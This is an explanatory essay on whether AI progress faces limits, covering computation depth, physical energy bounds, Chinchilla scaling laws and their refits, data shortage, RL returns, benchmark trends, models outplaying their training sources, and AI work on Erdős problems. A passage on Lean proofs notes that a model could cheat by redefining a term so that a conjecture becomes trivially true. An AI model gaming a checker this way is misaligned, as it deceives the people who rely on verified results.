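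An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position makes no difference to the game. AlphaZero did not use this fact and still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The programs differed in other ways too, so the match does not prove that building in this fact was useless. But it shows that a system can do without some helpful built-in knowledge if it has enough computation to learn from experience.

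An architecture also limits how many steps a system can take in sequence. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A model with 100 layers goes through about 100 stages of calculation to produce the next token, whether the question is easy or hard. It can do many calculations at once within a layer, but a long chain of calculations, each depending on the last, may need more layers than the model has.

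Suppose someone reads out 1,000 swaps of five cups and asks which cup now has the ball under it. Following the swaps one at a time takes 1,000 steps. A faster method is to combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combine those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. This takes only 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps, but 20 for a million, while a transformer has the same number of layers however long the list is. The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved that, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false, a transformer of fixed depth that answers immediately cannot solve all such problems at every length, however much it is trained.

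Written reasoning relaxes the limit, because the model reads each token it has written before producing the next one. If it writes 1,000 tokens of working, it goes through its layers 1,000 more times before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal have shown that, with enough written steps, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Their proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training might not find them.

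Finzi and colleagues tested the effect of extra steps in another experiment with rule 54. Some models predicted the final row directly, while others first generated the rows in between. With a small computing budget, the direct models did better. They could not calculate every step, so they had to learn more and more about the moving shapes and their collisions. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly overtook them, probably because they had learned the simple rule and could apply it repeatedly. They also needed to store less structure, so the extra computation had replaced some of the knowledge. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon with natural data, where more computation usually lets a model learn more structure.

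### How much computation physics allows

Physics limits how much computation can be done with a given amount of energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A typical AI chip of the early 2020s used about 700 watts to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. The energy used for one operation would be enough to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum.

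Each operation may have to erase many bits. If it erased 1,000, chips could still become about 240,000 times more efficient before they reached the limit. Colder surroundings would lower the minimum energy per operation, and so would designs that avoid erasing information. Silicon chips may level off well before any of these limits, as Ord warned.

Faster chips could also speed up the design of their successors. Ord discusses a model by Solomonoff in which AI systems do all the work of improving the chips they run on. If they take two years to double the chips' speed, the faster systems need only one year for the next doubling and half a year for the one after that, so the speed would become infinite after four years. Ord doesn't expect this to happen, because past improvements have required more and more researchers and money, and because manufacturing a new generation of chips takes time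 no matter how quickly AI systems design it. These are examples of the rising resistance that Benthall described.

The remaining room for improvement in software is harder to estimate because, for most tasks, nobody has proved how much computation the best possible method would need. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining almost 900 times fewer positions per second, although its network did more work on each position. Nobody knew in advance that such an improvement was possible, and others may remain undiscovered.

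But some problems would remain out of reach even with enormous resources. If erasing a bit took only the minimum energy possible at room temperature, the Sun's entire output could power about 10⁴⁷ erasures a second, roughly one for every possible chess position. *Learning to Play* estimates that shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, has 10⁷¹ positions. At that rate, one erasure per position would take more than a million times the present age of the universe. A proof could skip most of the positions, as the checkers proof did, but it would have to skip a far larger share of them to be feasible.

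## Do scaling laws show an approaching ceiling?

In checkers and Hex, researchers know what perfect play is and can measure how far a program falls short of it. They can't do this for language, because nobody knows how well an ideal predictor of text would do. Researchers can instead train language models of many sizes, measure how the loss falls as the models grow, and estimate where it would level off. They call a formula fitted to such measurements a scaling law.

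### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published the best-known scaling law. They worked at DeepMind, where they trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted this formula to the losses:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. The loss is in nats per token. A nat is the unit of log loss when using natural logarithms instead of base 2, and equals about 1.44 bits.

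E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, so it is the lowest loss the formula allows. The second term is the extra loss of a transformer with only N parameters, even after perfect training. The third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

The team then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but learned from much less text. The formula gives these losses for the two models, and for two imaginary models that are larger than Chinchilla:

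| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Gopher had too little text for its size, and Chinchilla outperformed it on a wide range of tests.

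Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a model with ten times as many of both needs 100 times the computation. The first such step beyond Chinchilla lowers the loss by 0.12 nats, and the second, which requires another 100-fold increase in computation, lowers it by only 0.06. On this formula, a model can always get closer to the floor, but each halving of the remaining distance requires about 100 times more computation.

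### What the floor measures

Hoffmann and colleagues write that E should correspond to the entropy of natural text. A model has an average loss of 1.94 nats if it always gives the true next token a probability of about 14%. At the floor of 1.69 nats, that probability would still be only about 18%, because a writer can continue most sentences in many reasonable ways.

The loss of 1.69 is an extrapolation to a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text, and no model in the study came close to it. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which fitted similar curves to text, images and video, treats such a floor as an estimate of the data's entropy only under assumptions about what happens with infinite data and computation. For example, if transformers had a weakness that no amount of text or size could fix, the fitted floor would include the loss it caused, and a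 different architecture might reach a lower loss.

The floor also depends on the kind of text. On the Pile, a varied collection of text, Chinchilla needed 0.34 bits per byte to predict computer code and 1.03 to predict logs of an online chat room. A company that trained its models on more code would probably measure a lower floor, even if its models were no better at finding patterns.

How well a model can predict text also depends on how much of the preceding text it can see. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relies on the fact that entropy never rises when a predictor can see more of that text. Suppose a letter ends with the sender's telephone number. No model, however intelligent, could predict the digits from the letter alone, but a model that could also read the sender's previous letter might predict them all. Some uncertainty may remain whatever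 the model can read. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) considers tasks in which the right answer is partly subjective, and concludes that if such a task requires a loss below a certain level, neither scaling nor extra context can achieve that loss.

So E is the counterpart of the noise in the coin example, which more knowledge could also lower.

### How firmly the measurements fix the floor

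The estimate of the floor moved when other researchers repeated the calculation. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the points in one of the published charts. Their best fit was:

loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.35 + 2085/D^0.37

With their unrounded constants, the new formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, and a model with ten times the parameters and data a loss of about 1.89. The new floor is 0.12 nats higher than the old one, about four times its standard error of 0.03. Chinchilla's distance from the floor shrinks from 0.25 nats to 0.16. The original formula gives the larger model a loss of 1.81, slightly below the new floor.

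A lead author of the original study confirmed that the main cause was software that stopped searching for the best constants too early. Hoffmann and colleagues had also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical dataset. The new estimate also has weaknesses. Besiroglu and colleagues could read each loss from the colours only to within about 0.01, and they left out five unusual runs.

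A floor is hard to estimate because curves with different floors can nearly match over the range that researchers have measured. Suppose three training runs, each with ten times the computation of the last, have losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.49. One curve that fits starts 1.0 above a floor of 2.0, and the gap shrinks by 30% at each step. Another starts 1.2 above a floor of 1.8, and the gap shrinks by 24.5% at each step. The second curve gives 3.00, 2.71 and 2.48, all within about 0.01 of the measured losses. But reaching a loss of 2.1 would take about 33 times as much computation under the first curve as under the second, and a loss of 1.9 would be impossible under the first.

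In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found the same problem in four sets of real training runs. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to each set in the usual way, then searched for other values of its five constants that fitted the data at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest training computation in the data. Depending on the set, the most pessimistic fit required 14 to 146 times as much computation as the most optimistic one to reach the same loss.

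Part of this spread arises because the usual search does not find the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a slower method that can prove how close a fit is to the best one. With it, they found that the usual fits had errors 2% to 180% larger than necessary. But a better search does not always remove the ambiguity. On artificial data, two curves whose errors were both within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75.

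The formula might also be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their smallest, middle and largest runs led to slightly different projections. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that with enough computation, E makes up nearly all of the loss, so every reasonable combination of model size and data gives about the same loss. Even if the formula is right, developers near this floor could no longer use it to choose between designs, some of which might be much more capable than others.

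### Why the last small reductions may matter most

Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.25 nats per token above the floor, but this adds up to about 25 nats over a 100-token paragraph. An ideal predictor would therefore typically give the paragraph someone actually wrote a probability about 50 billion times higher than Chinchilla does.

The essay *Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, describes what a model learns as its loss falls. An untrained model has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5 bits, learning words lowers it to between 3 and 4, and learning which words tend to occur together lowers it below 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense.

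After that, important abilities hardly affect the average. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" loses 1 bit on that word, or only about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Describing a character as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead is a much worse mistake, but it is so rare that it adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and argues that common sense, causal reasoning and an understanding of other people's motives are found in the last few tenths of a bit above that level.

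Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* points out that a few wrong tokens can also decide whether a model solves a hard problem. Suppose a solution is 2,000 tokens long and all but 20 are easy. A model that gets each of the 20 right with 90% probability completes the solution 12% of the time. Raising that probability to 99% raises the success rate to 82%, but lowers the average loss over the 2,000 tokens by less than a thousandth of a nat.

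A theory of why scaling laws exist leads to a similar conclusion. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that predicting text takes very many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, and that models learn the most frequently used ones first. If the frequencies fall off in the right way, the total loss follows a power law like the terms in the Chinchilla formula. Michaud and colleagues tentatively found this pattern among skills they identified inside language models.

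Suppose this theory is right and a model with ten times as many parameters can hold ten times as many skills. In the table above, the size term falls from 0.083 to 0.038 nats between Chinchilla and the model ten times larger. Nine-tenths of the larger model's skills would be new, but each would reduce the average loss very little, because people rarely need it when they write.

*Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) also attributes scaling laws to the data. It argues that nearly all natural datasets contain ever rarer features in this kind of pattern, and that a well-designed network learns as many of them as it can. On this view, any good learner's loss would fall by smaller and smaller amounts. This slowdown is not evidence that the learner is running out of things to learn or that its method is close to the best possible.

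*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tested whether size helps networks learn rare skills. The researchers trained small networks of different widths on 32 tasks at once, some of which made up as little as 0.25% of the examples. The narrow networks failed to learn the rare tasks even with ten times more training, while wider ones succeeded. In another test, the researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time. The narrow networks learned something each time the task reappeared, then lost it as training on the common tasks overwrote it, while the wider networks kept what they had learned and built on it.

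Huang and colleagues then inserted new tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare, complex ones. The Chinchilla formula also implies that more text cannot always make up for a lack of size. With unlimited text, a model of Chinchilla's size would still have a loss of 1.77, higher than the 1.75 of the largest model in the table. But a small model can often hold a rare skill if it is trained on that skill directly. It fails to learn the skill from ordinary text because common tasks crowd the skill out.

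None of this proves that a lower loss brings better reasoning, because the rare patterns could be mostly obscure facts, such as the results of minor football matches. Gwern lists this as a reason for doubt, and adds that learning to reason from text might take more text than exists. So a floor on the loss doesn't imply a ceiling on ability, and ability could stop improving even while the loss keeps falling.

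### Unlimited computation on a fixed amount of text

The experiments so far gave larger models more text, so they do not separate the effect of better learning from that of greater knowledge. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They looked for the lowest loss that any amount of computation could achieve on new text of the same kind.

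The usual approach is to make the model larger and train it on the same text several times. Both changes improved predictions at first, then made them worse because the models memorised details of the training text that did not apply elsewhere. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss was 3.75 nats.

Two old techniques improved on this. The first, weight decay, pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that setting, the loss fell smoothly as the models grew, on a curve that levelled off at 3.43. For the second, ensembling, Kim and colleagues trained several models separately on the same text and combined their predictions. Two models with 300 million parameters each eventually did better together than one with 600 million, perhaps because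 each had learned different features of the text.

| Method | Lowest loss | Text the usual method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| More weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | about 460 million tokens |
| Ensembles of unlimited number and model size | 3.17 | about 1 billion tokens |

The last two losses are extrapolations, and random variation between runs moved the estimate of 3.43 by up to 0.02. But most of the gain did not depend on extrapolation. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the usual method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. It was also about 9% better on three standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

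Better methods of learning from the same text lowered the loss by up to 0.58 nats per token, which is a direct measurement of improvement without new knowledge. The result also shows that a plateau can come from the learning method rather than the amount of text. Someone who had tried only the usual method might have concluded that 200 million tokens could not support a loss below 3.75. Nobody knows whether a still better method could go below 3.17.

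Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. As the text increased, the curves for all three methods approached similar floors, between 1.89 and 1.96. We would expect this if each method became an ideal predictor with unlimited text and computation, leaving only the entropy of the text. In that case, the better methods would reach the same floor with about a fifth of the text. However, Kim and colleagues describe the curves as noisy, and the floors are extrapolated from 1.6 billion tokens to infinity.

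Better methods also cannot extract what the text does not contain. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory of Michaud and colleagues to models that read the same text repeatedly, and notes that rereading creates no new rare skills. If a technique for repairing clocks never appears in the 200 million tokens and does not follow from anything that does, no amount of computation will teach it to the model.

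### The rising price of progress

Developers may soon face the same shortage of text on a much larger scale. According to Kim and colleagues, the computation spent on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has been growing fourfold each year, while the amount of text on the web grows by only 3% a year. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, so four times the computation calls for twice the text. After five years, a developer would want 32 times as much text, but the web would have grown by only 16%.

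*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that, if trends continue, at some time between 2026 and 2032 developers will be training models on roughly all the public text that people have written. According to the paper, progress could continue after that if models learn from text that other models generate, transfer skills from fields with more data, or use their data more efficiently. The Stanford experiments are evidence that more efficient use is possible.

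Under the Chinchilla formula, running out of text would have a modest effect on the average loss. A model of unlimited size trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.85, and one trained on 100 times as much text would have a loss of 1.73. The shortage could still matter a great deal if most rare skills depend on that small reduction in loss.

Companies no longer rely on pre-training alone. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) observes that "scaling" once meant adding parameters and data, and now also includes improving the data, training by reinforcement learning, and letting models reason for longer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The essay argues that clear scaling laws exist only for how the loss on a fixed kind of text depends on the model's size and the amount of that text. The Chinchilla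 floor therefore does not limit the gains from the newer methods.

Those gains may have their own diminishing returns. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord examined the charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first model trained to reason at length. He estimated that 100 times more reinforcement learning improved the model's score in a mathematics competition about as much as ten times more inference compute. In Jones's experiments with Hex, by contrast, ten times more training could replace about 15 times more search.

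Ord's explanation is that a model learns little from each attempt. If it writes 10,000 tokens and is then told only whether its answer was right, it receives at most 1 bit of information. When it predicts 10,000 tokens of someone else's text, it receives a correction after every token. At Chinchilla's loss, the text contains about 28,000 bits that the model did not predict. Most of this is noise, but even if only 1% were useful, the model would learn from 280 bits instead of one. However, the single bit is about exactly what the developers care about, and much of the text may be irrelevant to that.

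Companies could increase reinforcement learning cheaply at first because they had spent so little on it. Increasing spending on it tenfold raises the total training budget by 9% if it starts at 1% of that budget, but makes the total five and a half times as large if it starts at half. Ord thinks companies have made most of the cheap increases.

Ten times as much reasoning also makes each answer about ten times as expensive. A company pays for training once, however many people use the model, but it pays for inference compute every time the model answers a question. Users might accept the extra expense for a few important problems but not for everyday ones. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work, Ord expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027.

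All of these are limits on what developers can afford. A model that is too expensive to run still shows what is possible with the knowledge it has, and cheaper computation or a more efficient method could later make the same performance affordable.

### Trends in measured ability

Broad measures of AI ability showed no sign of levelling off up to September 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standardised tests, in its Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 in March 2023 and o1 a score of 142.3 in December 2024, an increase of about 9 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model a score of 167 in September 2026, an increase of about 16 points a year.

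The points have no natural unit, so going from 150 to 160 may not improve ability as much as going from 130 to 140, or may improve it more. The trend also describes progress per year, not per unit of computation. Companies spent far more on each new generation of models, so steady progress is compatible with diminishing returns to resources, as in Sam Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources used.

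The research organisation METR records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It also found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

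METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for its successor, Claude Mythos Preview. But METR warned in May 2026 that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. If the line on METR's chart flattened at this point, progress might have slowed, or METR might only need longer tasks.

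Other benchmarks have the same problem. Suppose a model gets half the questions on a test right, and its odds of answering a typical question correctly double every year. Its scores in successive years are 50%, 67%, 80%, 89%, 94%, 97% and 98%. The model improves by the same factor every year, and its yearly gain shrinks from 17 points to about 1 only because a score cannot exceed 100%.

Mistakes in a test can lower its ceiling further. In 2022, Chinchilla set a record on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, by answering 67.5% of the questions correctly. Gema and colleagues later estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A model could therefore know every subject perfectly and still lose several points. Testers respond by writing harder tests, but these may not stay hard for long. The best score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 rose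 from below 1% to over 60% within six months of its release.

A trend that has continued so far could still be approaching a ceiling. Ord points out that growth towards an upper limit can look almost exactly exponential until it gets close. In the standard model of such growth, the rate falls in proportion to the share of the limit already reached. Suppose time horizons double every four months when far below some maximum. At a tenth of the maximum, they would still double about every four and a half months, a difference too small to notice given how much the estimates vary. Only 13 months later, they would be at half the maximum and growing at half their original rate.

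## Can a system go beyond the knowledge it was trained on?

Language models learn to predict text, most of it written by people, so one might expect their ability to level off near that of the writers.

### Culture as the limit

*Limits to Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that data set a fundamental limit on intelligence in brains and machines. It draws on Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, which attributes human achievement to accumulated culture. According to the essay, parrots, elephants, dolphins and apes all reached a similar level of intelligence, and people went far beyond it because they imitate. Each generation copies earlier discoveries, which would otherwise die with the discoverer, and adds a little.

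The essay gives examples of how little people invent without this inheritance. Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years without inventing a system like the Hindu-Arabic numerals, which eventually arrived from elsewhere. Arctic explorers starved because they lacked the Inuit's knowledge of hunting, clothing and igloos. On this view, Einstein happened to be the first person in whose mind Maxwell's equations, Riemann's geometry and the Michelson–Morley experiment came together in the right way.

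An AI system that learned all of human culture would then be in the same position as a well-educated person. To go further, it would have to try new things, most of which would fail. The essay accepts that AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience at Go within days, but points out that the program could generate unlimited data by playing against itself, which a system learning about the real world cannot do.

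One commenter replied that some people are much better than others at reusing what they copy, and that most people with Einstein's education would not have discovered relativity. Another of the essay's examples, that Einstein never thought of putting wheels on his suitcase, partly weakens its argument. He knew about both wheels and suitcases, so he had the data he needed. He only had to consider combining them, and a computer can consider a great many combinations. The essay's explanation is that few simple ideas work, and that only real-world tests can show which ones do. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how often a thinker can test an idea without making a new observation.

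The essay also allows that a large group of AI agents could build their own culture. So even if the essay is right, it describes a limit on how far one learner can get alone, and shared knowledge can keep growing.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives a separate reply based on the training task itself, arguing that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the writer whose text it predicts. His simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Someone can write the line "5429, 61, 89" by choosing 61 and 89 and multiplying them, but a model has to factor 5429 to predict the numbers that follow it.

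A text could list, on each line, the product of two 300-digit primes followed by the primes themselves. A model that could not factor the product would have a prediction loss of nearly 1,000 bits per line. A predictor with unlimited computing power would lose at most 1 bit, because it would not know which prime comes first. The writer only needs to be able to find primes and multiply them.

Predicting ordinary text can be harder than writing it. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, which the scientists may not have been able to predict. A person can spend an hour writing a rap battle, while a model has to predict each word in one pass through its layers. People also make mistakes, and a model that predicts exactly which mistake someone will make must understand something that the person does not.

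In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, critics objected that a difficult training task does not guarantee a capable model. They argued that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach, and that no known training method would teach a model to factor 600-digit numbers. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was claiming only that the task keeps rewarding improvement after a model passes human ability. On that reading, he refutes the idea that a model trained on human text cannot exceed human ability, but leaves open whether any model will.

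Better prediction also doesn't automatically produce better work. A model that perfectly predicts the moves of weak chess players will predict their blunders too. If it plays the moves it predicts, it will blunder as often as they do.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a simple way around this. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on records of human chess games, drawn from about one billion on the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the text of each record one character at a time. Their input did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1,500.

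Each model then played 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish at each of three difficulty levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached ratings of around 1,500. On the usual scale, a player rated 450 points above an opponent would score about 93% against them. The third model did not exceed the players it had learned from.

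The improvement depended on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, a model plays each move as often as it predicts that people would. Near temperature 0, it almost always plays the move it predicts is most likely. Suppose that in some position 40% of players choose the best move and 10% choose each of six bad ones. At temperature 1 the model plays the best move 40% of the time, but at temperature 0 it always does, because that move is more common than any single bad one.

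Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplified conditions, that a model that perfectly imitates its teachers cannot beat the best of them at temperature 1, because its score is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature turns this average into a majority vote, which helps only if the teachers make different mistakes. If half of them made the same mistake and 40% found the best move, the model at temperature 0 would make that mistake every time.

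For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised its chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of about 2 percentage points per move. Most of that gain came from a few positions where the improvement was much larger, which supports the explanation that the model was avoiding occasional blunders.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed to improve on its teachers because their games were less varied. In common positions, the players rated up to 1,500 did choose from a narrower range of moves than the weaker groups. However, all three models ended up at about the same strength, so it may instead be that a network of this size, playing without a board, cannot get much beyond 1,500 whatever games it learns from.

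According to the paper, the experiment provides no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. It shows that a group's combined knowledge can exceed that of any member, and that a model can extract this knowledge.

In a later paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two other ways for a model to surpass its sources. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts different parts of it, and trained the language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. They first reproduced the voting result. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

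Voting fails when most people share a misconception, but a model can still give the right answer if people write more about what they know. If three lawyers each write 100 correct comments on a point of law, and 200 other people each write one comment repeating the same mistake, 60% of the comments are right even though almost everyone is wrong. In the experiments, models could reach high accuracy this way even when each expert knew only a small part of the facts.

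The third way produces answers that none of the experts could have given. One writer might know who designed a bridge, and another might know where that designer was born. A model trained on both writers' work might be able to say where the bridge's designer was born, though neither writer could. Abreu and colleagues expect this to work when the model tends towards simple solutions and combining facts is simpler than memorising every combination. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports signs of a similar ability in chess, where models applied the rules they had learned to boards very different from those in their training data.

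### Learning from answers that a program can check

All these models learned only from what their sources wrote. Reinforcement learning can add to that when a program can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts on average. In 1,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The program finds the successful attempt, and training makes the model more likely to reason that way again. When the model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, it can begin to solve slightly harder problems.

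The correct solution doesn't have to appear in the training text, but the model must already be good enough to find it occasionally. If the model would succeed only once in a trillion attempts, the checker would in practice reject every attempt, and training would have nothing to reinforce.

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who helped create AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that models will soon have learned most of what human data can teach them, and that they will make further progress by learning from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. For problems outside mathematics, they suggest rewards based on measurements, such as a person's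 heart rate or the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

A reliable checker is hard to build even in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that some problems ask for an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to test. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. An earlier collection of open problems from Epoch AI relied on testable objects, but Epoch had to remove two of the problems in July 2026 because its programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution.

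Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer check each step of a general argument. A model could still cheat, for example by redefining a term so that the conjecture became trivially true, so the program that Adamczewski and Bloom use compares every relevant definition with a trusted copy. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

Translating a proof into Lean can also take more work than finding it. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the written proof was 18 pages long, while the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on.

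Without a formal check, people have to judge the proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, in which 30 experts reviewed 39 AI-written proofs, with two or three reading each one. No company could have experts do this for the millions of attempts that reinforcement learning may need. Current checkers also can't determine which questions are worth asking. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it.

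### Open mathematical problems in 2026

Open problems are a good test of whether a model can go beyond its training data, since no complete solution exists for it to repeat. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed, and said he had found it using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came out in August.

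In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a report that two other models then proved one of the ten results in an ordinary chat. He concludes that the main obstacle is often that nobody has asked a model the right question. But the people who repeated the result already knew the problem was solvable, which made it a better choice than most open problems.

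Announcements like these do not show how often the models fail. To find out, Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, to choose the most interesting and difficult ones that were still open, and he chose 68 conjectures. Five models each had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

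OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Including the failures, each solution cost about $10,000. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more. The table gives its results across all attempts.

| Problem | What it asks | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can a set of numbers be if no two groups of them have the same sum? | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
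| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours if all its finite parts nearly need only two? | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers? | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How fast can a graph grow while avoiding a particular pattern? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

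Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 when he was 18, is about sets of whole numbers in which no two groups have the same sum. The sets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 both qualify, but the second has a smaller largest number. If a set of n numbers starts at 1 and keeps doubling, its largest number is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a qualifying set could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction people had found brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes for large enough sets.

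These extra attempts brought the total cost to more than $220,000 and produced more solutions, but most of the problems remained unsolved. Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the conjectures it never solved, between two and five on each.

In October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems tried. They very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 on average. If the failed attempts cost as much, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000, a range that includes the figure from Epoch's test.

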